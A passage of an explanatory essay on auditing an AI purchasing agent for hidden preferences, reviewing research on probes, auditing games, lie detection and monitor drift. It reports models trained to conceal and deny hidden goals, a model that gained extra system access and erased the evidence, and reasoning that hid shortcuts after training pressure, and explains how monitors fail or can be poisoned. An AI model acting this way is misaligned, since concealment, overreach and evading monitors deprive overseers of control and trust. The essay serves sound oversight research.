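Another approach is to give the model many choices and work out what ranking would explain them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model pairs of outcomes, in both orders, and made it pick one. They then fitted a statistical model in which the value of outcome $x$ varies from one answer to the next around a mean $m_x$, with variance $v_x$. The language model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

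$$z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}.$$

If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 73% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. The value these models put on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

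In the ordering model, choices like these would be enough to find $b$. An agent with bias $b$ assigns a loss of $(x-b)^2$ to having $x$ units left over and $(y+b)^2$ to being $y$ units short. For a positive bias, the two are equally bad when

$$x=y+2b.$$

The chain could therefore look for the amount of leftover stock that the agent considers as bad as a shortage of 100 units. That amount is 100 units for a neutral agent and 900 for an agent with a bias of 400. The bias is half the difference between the leftover stock and the shortage.

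But an overstocker that wants a high cap can answer as a neutral agent would, so these choices don't verify its preferences either. Indirect questions may help when a model doesn't recognize their purpose. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they note that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. A capable purchasing agent, however, could easily guess the purpose of a questionnaire about leftover stock. Even sincere answers might not carry over to its job, since the exchange rates that Trhlik and colleagues measured depended heavily on the surrounding task.

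Mazeika and colleagues also looked for these preferences in the models' activations. They trained linear probes to predict each outcome's mean and variance, and in larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted values did. They conclude that the models represent utilities internally. However, the probes learned from the models' own answers, so if an agent misstated its preferences, a probe would learn to predict the misstatement. As with beliefs, accurate prediction also does not show that the model uses what the probe has found.

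### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's goal without knowing in advance what to look for. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of getting high scores from reward models, which imitate human ratings to score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Then they rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws and for concealing this. The resulting model also exploited the other five, and new flaws described in a news article it had just been shown.

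This training changed the model's beliefs and its preferences separately. After reading the documents, the model knew about the flaws but exploited them no more than the original model. It began to exploit them only after it received the rewards. A model that received the rewards without the documents showed much less of the behaviour, presumably because it did not know which responses reward models were supposed to rate highly.

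Four teams that knew nothing about this then investigated the model. Two of them used *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into many *features*. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the training texts that activate it most strongly. Some teams also *prefilled* answers: they wrote the start of the model's reply, such as a private note about what it must not mention, and let the model continue.

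| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A feature for reward-model flaws | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Features and prefilled answers | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Did not find it | more than 70 |

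All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the pretraining sample. The fourth team identified less than 15% of the behaviours, and the hardware chain is in the same position as that team.

The first team's speed is weaker evidence for interpretability than it seems. The team found the feature by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence in an ordinary search by meaning, without using the audited model, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th.

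They did find that, in 100 ordinary chats, two features for reward-model flaws were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn. A text search could not have found this. The model apparently carried information about these flaws into conversations unrelated to reward models. But the features may represent what the model knew rather than what it wanted. An auditor could check by looking for them in the earlier version, which knew about the flaws but did not have the habit.

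Marks and colleagues also strengthened and weakened features to see which ones affected the behaviour. The size of the effects usually made sense, but the direction often did not. For some flaws, strengthening the relevant feature made the model less likely to exploit them.

Other methods can also fail to show the direction of a preference. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words whose scores change when developers fine-tune a model. Applied to a model with these 52 flaws, it found "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI", which reveal several flaws and their common theme. But the words don't show whether the model favors or avoids something. The flaw involving chocolate is a reward for using it, while the one involving Kotlin, a programming language, is a penalty for a certain kind of code. Similarly, the chain might learn that its agent cares about stock levels but not whether it prefers them high or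 low.

### When better tools do not help the auditor

An audit by people is hard to repeat, because people who have learned a model's hidden behaviour can't investigate it afresh. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead gave an AI agent 56 models to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or encouraging users to become attached. The researchers trained each model on either demonstrations of its behaviour or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to stop it from confessing. The agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

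With chat access alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The most helpful addition was a tool that had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised success to 58.0%. White-box tools, which read or alter activations, did worse. With the milder secrecy training, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents but made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. With the stronger secrecy training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

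The investigating agent often failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A tool meant to make models more honest reduced success to 22.3%, because it often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued those instead. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with such tools.

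White-box tools sometimes made a large difference. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, 8 using a sparse autoencoder, and 14 using a tool that answers questions about activations. No white-box tool helped with models that gave uncritical praise only to Anthropic researchers. The agent found that behaviour using a tool that made the models write the user's side of the conversation, because they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

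These success rates do not measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless model, because every target had a hidden behaviour and the agent always had to submit ten guesses. The chain could not base a cap on a list of ten possible preferences, but it could use the list to decide which preferences to test for.

### The same denial from two models

*Telling FIBS* describes a test for a goal that the researchers can already name. It uses eight versions of one Qwen model, each with a hidden goal that it denies when asked. Seven come from Cooney and colleagues, including one that answers maths questions wrongly in English but not in Spanish. The eighth recommends renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, when its instructions identify the user as an enterprise customer.

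The researchers ask each model about its own goal and about the other models' goals. A model that denies wanting to promote Bird Labs is therefore lying if it is the Bird Labs model and telling the truth otherwise. If a lie and an honest denial have the same wording, a reader can't tell them apart. The researchers remove the written reasoning so that the transcripts have the same form, and add the usual follow-up question about truthfulness. For the Bird Labs goal, the probe flags 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

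Bird Labs is also the easiest of the eight cases. The table shows how many lies three methods caught when the researchers set the thresholds to allow at most 2% false positives. The second method is an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The third uses no activations and compares how likely the model is to admit having lied with how likely it is to deny it.

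| Hidden goal or behaviour | Probe | Activation oracle | Model's own answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 50% | 42% | 35% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 48% | 92% | 74% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers uncritically | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 37% | 31% | 28% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 25% | 88% | 61% |
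| Promotes itself | 17% | 44% | 43% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Median | 40% | 43% | 39% |

At even odds, a test with 94% recall and 3% false positives would be worth $496 a week to the chain. With the median recall of 40% and 2% false positives, it would be worth about $113, or 18% of the value of perfect knowledge. The probe's median is also hardly better than the median for the model's own answer probabilities.

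### Why the newer probes did better

Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on the seven earlier models. *Telling FIBS* compares the two sets of results using honest answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age. The best earlier probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, and the new one had 0.94. The earlier probe was trained on the model's own true and false answers about which country a city is in, and it read one layer at a single word. The new one was trained on the much broader FIBS data and read six layers across the whole last exchange.

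Simple one-layer probes trained on the new data had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 at the deeper layers. At the best of those layers, the wider reading therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest comes from the training data, the choice of questions and other differences, whose effects the researchers have not separated. On the model that fails maths questions, the new probe did slightly worse than the old one.

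The earlier probes failed partly because of their thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues set so that a probe would flag 1% of ordinary chatbot answers. On the models with hidden goals, one of their probes had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, so it ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold hardly separated them. The new probe's median recall of 40% at 2% false positives gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, not far above the 0.65 of Cooney and colleagues' best probe, although the questions and thresholds differ.

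### Believing in a goal and having one

The test of denials checks whether a model believes it has a goal, but not whether the goal affects what the model does. In the Bird Labs case, the evidence for that effect comes from the model's answers to questions about chips. It recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free users.

A model can have a goal without believing that it does. The model that fails maths questions may be an example, since neither the probe nor the activation oracle detected much sign of lying when it denied its goal. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the previous turn contained an example of the model failing a question. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal without such a reminder. Its reasoning also tends to describe what it was trained to do instead of what it does,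 which may make the probe less accurate.

Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has misaligned goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. An agent that overstocks because its reward penalised empty shelves more than leftover stock could easily be like this. It might sincerely deny any wish to overstock, and a perfect lie detector would find no lie. An agent could also make the opposite mistake, believing that it overstocks because it has read that models like it do, when it actually orders correctly.

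### Descriptions of activations in words

Probes and hidden-goal questions require researchers to name the goal first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method without this requirement. One language model turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, producing $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for making the error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ small. To do well, the first model has to put information about the activation into its description.

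These descriptions have given researchers something close to a motive for an agent's actions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) recounts an investigation of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had found a way to give itself greater access to a system and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. A record of the agent's actions would have shown the removal but not the reason for it. But an intention at one moment does not establish a standing preference, since the agent might have wanted to avoid detection in pursuit of almost any goal.

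Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation, the kind of model Marks and colleagues had used. AI investigators found the motivation more often with the new method than without it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that investigators using the method could succeed even without the model's training data. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026) gives their success rate as 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the alternatives, which means at least 85% of the audits still failed.

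The wording of a description can mislead. Dubach points out that descriptions sound like private thought partly because of the initial training examples, for which a Claude model had to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like. If a description contains "wants to", the phrase may come more from those examples than from the activation. The descriptions also contain many false claims, which Bazzani and Mossing reduced by having a judge reward true claims and penalise false ones near the end of training. And since the method rewards reconstruction, a description can omit a goal with little loss of reward if the goal barely affects the activation.

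Another result is more discouraging for reading biases. Bazzani and Mossing gave a model 30 questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they tried to tell from the description whether it would have answered differently without the mark. Longer training and better designs hardly helped. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances. A preference is largely a matter of what an agent would do in other circumstances, so the chain may have to include tests that vary them.

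### Direction, size and range

The chain sets its cap at $1-b$, so it needs to know $b$, not just that its agent has a hidden goal. Bergemann and colleagues allow both the direction and the size of $b$ to be unknown. If the agent wants to order 400 units too few, its highest order is 600 units, and a cap of 600 never restrains it. The chain would lose about $11,700 a week. The right rule for this agent is a minimum order of 400 units, which reduces the loss to about $7,500. If the chain knew the size of $b$ but not the direction, it could choose the useless cap.

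The size of the bias can matter more than whether there is one. Suppose half of agents are neutral, a quarter want to order 100 units too many, and a quarter want to order 400 too many. By the earlier formulas, knowing each agent's exact bias is worth about $500 a week. A perfect test for any bias is worth about $240, because it puts the mild and severe cases under the same cap. A perfect test for a bias above 200 units is worth about $490. A developer testing denials should therefore ask the agent whether it aims to order at least 200 units more than it expects to sell, instead of whether it aims to overstock. The eight models in *Telling FIBS* had different kinds of goal, so their results do not show whether a probe could detect a lie about an amount.

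The reading must also cover the situations in which the agent will work. Suppose it overstocks by 400 units only when a supplier is running a promotion, which happens one week in five. A developer that examined it in ordinary weeks would correctly find no bias. If the chain then removed the cap, it would lose an average of $3,200 a week. A permanent cap of 821 units would reduce that loss to about $1,970, and a cap of 600 that applied only during promotions would reduce it to about $1,490. The developer would have to think of simulating a promotion to find out that the second cap was the right one.

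## Checking again when the agent changes

A developer that examined the agent during a promotion and found no bias would have learned only about the weights and instructions in use at the time, and both are likely to change. The developer may train the model further, the hardware chain may fine-tune it on its own records, the agent may build up notes that alter how it acts, and the company that serves the model may replace it without telling anyone. Any of these can change the agent's preferences. New weights can also make the probe inaccurate, so repeating an old test on a new model may give a wrong result.

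### Further training by the developer

Some stages of training change a model's values more than others. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as abortion. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, set those stances, and later training on people's preferences between answers hardly changed them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also traces many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, and found that removing examples with undesirable properties from the data often works surprisingly poorly. Later stages can still matter, since the goblin habit in OpenAI's models came from a reward.

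Probes often keep their ability to rank cases through such training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to a chat version of each model and a version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the main set of prompts changed by only -0.011 to +0.027. A linear probe's score depends only on movement along its weights, so activations can move a long way at right angles to them without affecting the score.

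The effect of post-training on a probe also depends on where the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and final models with little loss when they read the text itself. At the last position, where the answer forms, probes did less well after post-training in four of six model families, even when they were trained and tested on the same version of the model. A probe meant to catch an agent's intention just before it acts would probably read near that position.

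After an agent is updated, a probe may still rank cases well but have very different error rates. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed across 16 updates of public models. When Mistral-7B went from its base version to its chat version, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose to 15.12%, while AUROC, a measure of ranking, fell by only 0.0058. Between two chat versions of the same model, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, with almost no change in AUROC. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless cases cross the threshold.

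In the first of those updates, recall rose from 40% to 79%, but false alarms rose too. If a bias probe changed in the same way, and 5% of agents were overstockers, the chance that a flagged agent was an overstocker would fall from 67% to 22%, so a chain that kept its old cap for flagged agents would mostly be restraining neutral agents.

### Fine-tuning by the firm

The chain might fine-tune its agent on years of orders by human buyers, intending only to teach it the product range. Such narrow training can also change how the agent behaves on other tasks. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models that showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on medicine, finance or sport. On prompts about other subjects, between 27% and 35% of their answers were misaligned. The paper also used a validation set of ten pairs, each with a fixed aligned answer and a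 fixed misaligned one. After fine-tuning, the misaligned answer became more likely relative to the aligned one in nine of the ten pairs for each model.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the task performance. A firm that fine-tunes through a developer's interface may not be able to choose an earlier checkpoint, but lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

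Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used the same procedure to measure eight behaviours, including deception and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 data sets. Models with almost the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also reports a change that a single overall score would have missed. When it detects no change, it gives the largest change it could have missed. The chain needs that kind of bound for overstocking, because a model could pass all eight of Domingues and colleagues' tests and still have begun to overstock.

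Fine-tuning also degrades probes more than other common updates do. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested fixed probes on two models after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, probes for private information had drops this large in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes for whether a model should refuse a request. A firm that only compresses its model therefore has much less reason to pay for a new reading than one that fine-tunes it.

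### Repairing the probe

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the information was still there but had moved. Another repair takes less work because it needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 of the damaged cases on which Duan tried it, but a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that with one common way of fitting the map, the false positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every comparison.

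Their simpler remedy is to score 1,000 stored harmless prompts on the new model and move the threshold until it flags 1% of them. This restored the false positive rate in all nine comparisons where they tried it. But the stored prompts need protection, because replacing ten of them with high-scoring harmful prompts would raise the threshold so much that the probe would catch fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

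The same stored prompts can show whether a repair is necessary. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of their scores before the update, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the values after it, and $T$ the threshold. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the false positive rate changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

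where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the average score rises by half a standard deviation and the spread widens by 20%, a rate of 1% becomes about 6.4%. In the updates that started from base models, Shire and Kim's check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved. A check based on AUC flagged 2%.

These repairs work because a harmless prompt remains harmless when the model changes, but an agent that was neutral before an update may not be neutral after it. If a bias probe gives a higher score after an update, either the agent has become more biased or the probe has become less accurate. Moving the threshold until the agent passes would hide any real increase in bias. To tell which has happened, the developer would have to train new overstocking and neutral versions of the updated model and test the probe on them, so a proper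 retest takes a lot of work.

### Notes, memory and long tasks

An agent can change even if its weights don't. Suppose an empty shelf brings complaints, and the purchasing agent writes itself a note to order generously, which it then reads every week. Tian's model allows for this because an agent's actions and their results can affect its next type. Trhlik and colleagues found that models' exchange rates between outcomes depend on the surrounding task, so months of accumulated notes could plausibly shift those rates too.

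The probe still fits the model in this case, but its thresholds may not suit the new inputs. Shire and Kim cite work in which changed inputs reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold more than one would expect from the AUROC. The chain should therefore ask for readings taken with the agent's current memory loaded, not with an empty one.

The chain can also run the agent on the same week's data with and without its notes. If the agent orders 500 units without them and 620 with them, the notes account for the extra 120. They may have changed the agent's demand forecast or its preferences, but the chain can remove them in either case. An agent can also drift within a single session during a long task, and restarting it at intervals from a saved, tested state limits how far it drifts.

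### Checking which model answers

A firm that rents a model may not know that the model has changed. According to the Japanese technology site Sumahon (2026), users of Google's Gemini 4 Neon complained in December 2026 that it had become weaker, and a Google DeepMind engineer denied it. Users' impressions cannot settle such a dispute. The version name that comes with each answer cannot settle it either, because the provider can attach any name to any model.

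If the chain runs the model on its own computers, the check is easy. A *cryptographic hash* turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one weight changes the string. The examiner puts the hash of the weights in its report, and the chain compares it with the hash of the file it loads. The instructions, the memory and any added adapters need hashes too, because they affect the agent's type.

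Checking a rented model requires the provider's help. Some chips can sign a statement of which software and data they have loaded, using a key that the computer's operator cannot read. If that statement includes the hash of the weights, the chain can compare it with the examiner's hash. This is hard evidence in the economists' sense if the chain trusts the chip's maker and the statement covers the machine that answers the chain's requests.

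Without such a statement, the chain can compare behaviour. It saves the model's answers to several hundred prompts during the examination and repeats the prompts later, with random variation turned off. Small numerical differences between computers can still change some answers, so the chain first has to measure how often that happens. Suppose an unchanged model gives a different answer to 1% of prompts and a replacement would differ on 5%. With 300 prompts, the chain would expect 3 differences from the unchanged model and 15 from the replacement. If it raises an alarm at 8 or more, it has about a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 2% chance of missing the replacement.

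The prompts should look like ordinary orders, or a provider could recognise them and send them to the old model. A match is also weak evidence about rare situations, since a replacement that differed only during promotions would pass unless some of the prompts involved promotions. A mismatch shows only that something has changed, which may be no more than quantisation.

### How today's type predicts tomorrow's

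Once the chain knows that its agent has changed, it has to decide how far it can still rely on the old reading. Tian builds on 2014 work by the economists Pavan, Segal and Toikka, who studied people whose private information, or type, changes over time. Their *impulse response* is the effect of a small change in today's type on a later type. If a bias follows $b_{t+1}=\gamma b_t+\varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, the impulse response after $k$ updates is $\gamma^k$.

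With two types, the corresponding number is the probability that an agent will be neutral later if it is neutral now, minus the probability if it is an overstocker now. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of turning a neutral agent into an overstocker and never does the reverse. After ten updates, an agent that started neutral is still neutral with probability 0.82 and one that started as an overstocker never is, so the difference is 0.82. If each update also had a 5% chance of turning an overstocker neutral, the probabilities would be 0.85 and 0.37, and the difference would fall to 0.48. The agent that started neutral would be a slightly safer choice than before, but the original reading would be less useful for choosing between agents.

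*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations on test prompts before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those prompts afterwards. A developer might use such predictions to decide which models to retest first.

The impulse response also affects how strict the rules should be over time. A principal that relies on reports restricts some types more than it would like, so that other types do not imitate them. Restrictions far in the future do little to deter imitation, because today's type is a poor predictor of the agent's type by then. In Tian's example, the restrictions used to deter imitation therefore shrink in proportion to the impulse response. With $\gamma=0.9$, they would be about a third as strong after ten updates as at the start. The agent would gain freedom over time without having proved anything, because what it originally hid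 would have become less relevant.

Two complications limit this result. First, if the principal cannot see the agent's actions, it may need other restrictions to make the agent obey, and those may not fade. Second, when agents can understate an ability but not overstate it, fewer lies are possible, so the usual formula gives only a bound on what the principal must concede to keep them honest. Tian adds a term called the *verification wedge* to account for the gap.

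### When to test again

Suppose an accurate test has just shown that the hardware chain's agent is neutral. Each update has a 2% chance of giving it a bias of 0.4, and no update removes the bias. After $n$ updates, the agent is still neutral with probability $0.98^n$. With this probability, the earlier formulas for an uncertain bias give the best cap and the weekly value of knowing the agent's type again.

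| Updates since the clean reading | Chance that the agent is still neutral | Best cap | Weekly value of perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 | $0 |
| 1 | 98% | 943 | $73 |
| 5 | 90% | 876 | $283 |
| 10 | 82% | 829 | $447 |
| 20 | 67% | 769 | $601 |
| 35 | 49% | 715 | $623 |

The certificate loses its value gradually, so the chain can lower the cap a little after every update. After 35 updates, the cap is back to roughly the 717 units the chain would allow an agent it had never tested. Counting updates works better than setting an expiry date in months, since a model might receive no updates in one quarter and six in the next.

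A new test is worth more if a bad result lets the chain replace the agent instead of only lowering its cap. Suppose a perfect test costs $C$, the developer restores a neutral agent at no charge after a failed test, and an undetected overstocker costs the chain $\ell$ between one update and the next. Let $p$ be the chance that an update spoils the agent. If the chain tests after every $n$th update and leaves the cap at 1,000 units, its average cost per update is

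$$\frac{C}{n}+\frac{\ell}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)\;\approx\;\frac{C}{n}+\frac{\ell p\,(n-1)}{2}.$$

The first term falls as tests become rarer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at about

$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{p\,\ell}}.$$

An overstocker without a cap costs $16,000 a week, so $\ell$ is $64,000 if updates come every four weeks. For a test that costs $10,000, $n^*$ is 3.95, so the chain should test after every fourth update, at an average cost of about $4,400 per update. If it also lowers the cap between tests, as in the table, it can test after every fifth update instead, at about $3,700 per update. If a test costs four times as much, the chain should test half as often.

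The 2% is the least certain number in this calculation. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, a developer would need 149 independent updates without a spoiled agent, which would take more than 11 years at one update every four weeks. If the true rate were 8%, the chain should test after every second update. It might test often at first and space the tests out only as evidence accumulates from many models that went through similar updates.

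An imperfect test also removes only part of the doubt that updates create. After ten updates, the chance of a spoiled agent is 18%. A clean result from a probe with 94% recall and 3% false positives lowers it to 1.4%, less than a single update would add. *Telling FIBS* found a median recall of 40% for hidden goals. With that recall and 2% false positives, a clean result lowers the chance only to 12%, about the level after six updates. The chain would be paying for a test that removes the doubt from about four updates instead of all ten.

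### Fixed dates or surprises

A fixed schedule is best when the chain only wants information. If it instead tested after each update with probability one in four, it would run as many tests on average, but an overstocker could go unnoticed during the longer gaps between tests. The chain's average cost would rise from about $4,400 per update to $6,100.

Surprise inspections are useful if they could lead somebody to behave better. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality and a regulator that can learn the quality only by paying for an inspection. If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at regular intervals. If it mainly wants to motivate the firm to maintain quality, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment, because a firm that has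 just passed a scheduled inspection could relax until the next one approaches. A 2018 version of the paper describes a policy that separates recently inspected firms from the others and inspects the others at random.

The developer of an AI system is often the one who could gain from being less careful. The developer decides how carefully to choose the training data and check the result, while a purchasing agent has no control over whether the next update will change its preferences. The chain therefore has reason to test the agent after every set number of updates and to have an auditor inspect the developer's procedures at unpredictable times.

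In other models, fixed dates are best even where effort matters. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), a firm can fall out of compliance at random times, and the principal wants it to report this. The best policy is to inspect periodically and suspend inspections while the firm admits to a problem. Similarly, if a developer promptly reported an update that went wrong, its audits could be suspended until it had fixed the agent.

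*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball et al., 2023) finds that periodic inspections work better if the inspected party's effort mainly brings a success sooner, and random inspections work better if it mainly delays a failure. Careful training that prevents a harmful preference fits the second description, which strengthens the case for surprise audits of the developer.

### Training that spoils the instrument

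An update can also make a test less informative without removing the behaviour it is meant to detect. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning.

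Over the run, language about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent. According to a passage of Google's safety report quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. A developer that counted only mentions would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The recall of a monitor that catches every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89% to 64%.

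The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the idea that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But developers sometimes put training pressure on reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to such pressure in around 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such accident.

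The damage also affects probes, because researchers partly rely on written reasoning to check them, as Cooney and colleagues did with their model organisms. More generally, models can learn to evade a reading that developers use in training, so a reading is more trustworthy if developers did not use it to produce the model.

A new version may also leave less reasoning to read. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text than earlier models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote, had warned that readable reasoning may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. If the chain's certificate depends on an examiner reading the agent's reasoning, it should lapse as soon as a new version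 stops writing that reasoning down, even if there have been few updates.

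## Judging interpretability findings supplied by the developer

The hardware chain rents its agent, so the developer chooses the readings, runs them and decides which results to publish. The developer also earns more if the chain trusts the agent. The chain can still learn from a published finding if a developer with a biased agent would have been less likely to publish it.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

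$$\frac{\Pr(\text{biased}\mid\text{finding})}{\Pr(\text{neutral}\mid\text{finding})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{biased})}{\Pr(\text{neutral})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{finding}\mid\text{biased})}{\Pr(\text{finding}\mid\text{neutral})}.$$

Suppose the chain thinks its agent is as likely to be biased as not. If a developer with a biased agent would be a fifth as likely to publish the finding as one with an unbiased agent, the chance of bias falls from 50% to 17%. If both would be equally likely to publish it, the chance stays at 50%, no matter how technical the finding sounds.

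The table sorts what developers publish by how hard it would be to publish the same thing about a biased agent.

| What the developer offers | What it would take if the agent were biased | What the chain still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A bare statement, such as "we found no hidden goals" | Writing the sentence | Everything |
| Results and methods, but no access | Inventing data, or running tests until one comes out clean | That the results are real and complete |
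| Results that an outsider with access confirmed | Passing the outsider's checks, or controlling what the outsider sees | The outsider's skill, independence and access |
| Results on weights that anyone can download | Passing a test that anyone can repeat | That the rented model has the same weights |

Shire and Kim's measurements of false alarms on Mistral-7B belong in the last row, because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat them. Findings about Claude or Gemini cannot go in that row while those models' weights are private. A chain that ran an open model could have such a finding about its own agent, once it had checked that its model file matched the one tested.

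### What Anthropic and Google have reported

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, which describes the model's abilities and risks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of a METR report, mentions an Anthropic system card that described features for "strategic manipulation" in a model's activations. Readers cannot repeat that measurement. To interpret it, they would also need to know how often the same features are active in harmless work, such as discussing a chess game, and only Anthropic can find out. But a company trying to reassure its customers is unlikely to invent such a result, so readers have good reason to believe that Anthropic did find these features.

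Google's account of the training run that accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning is believable for the same reason. It is also easier to test, because it concerns a training method and not just one private model. Anyone could apply a similar penalty to an open model and count the shortcuts it stops mentioning. That would show whether the effect is real, though not whether the share of unmentioned shortcuts in Google's run reached 36.4%.

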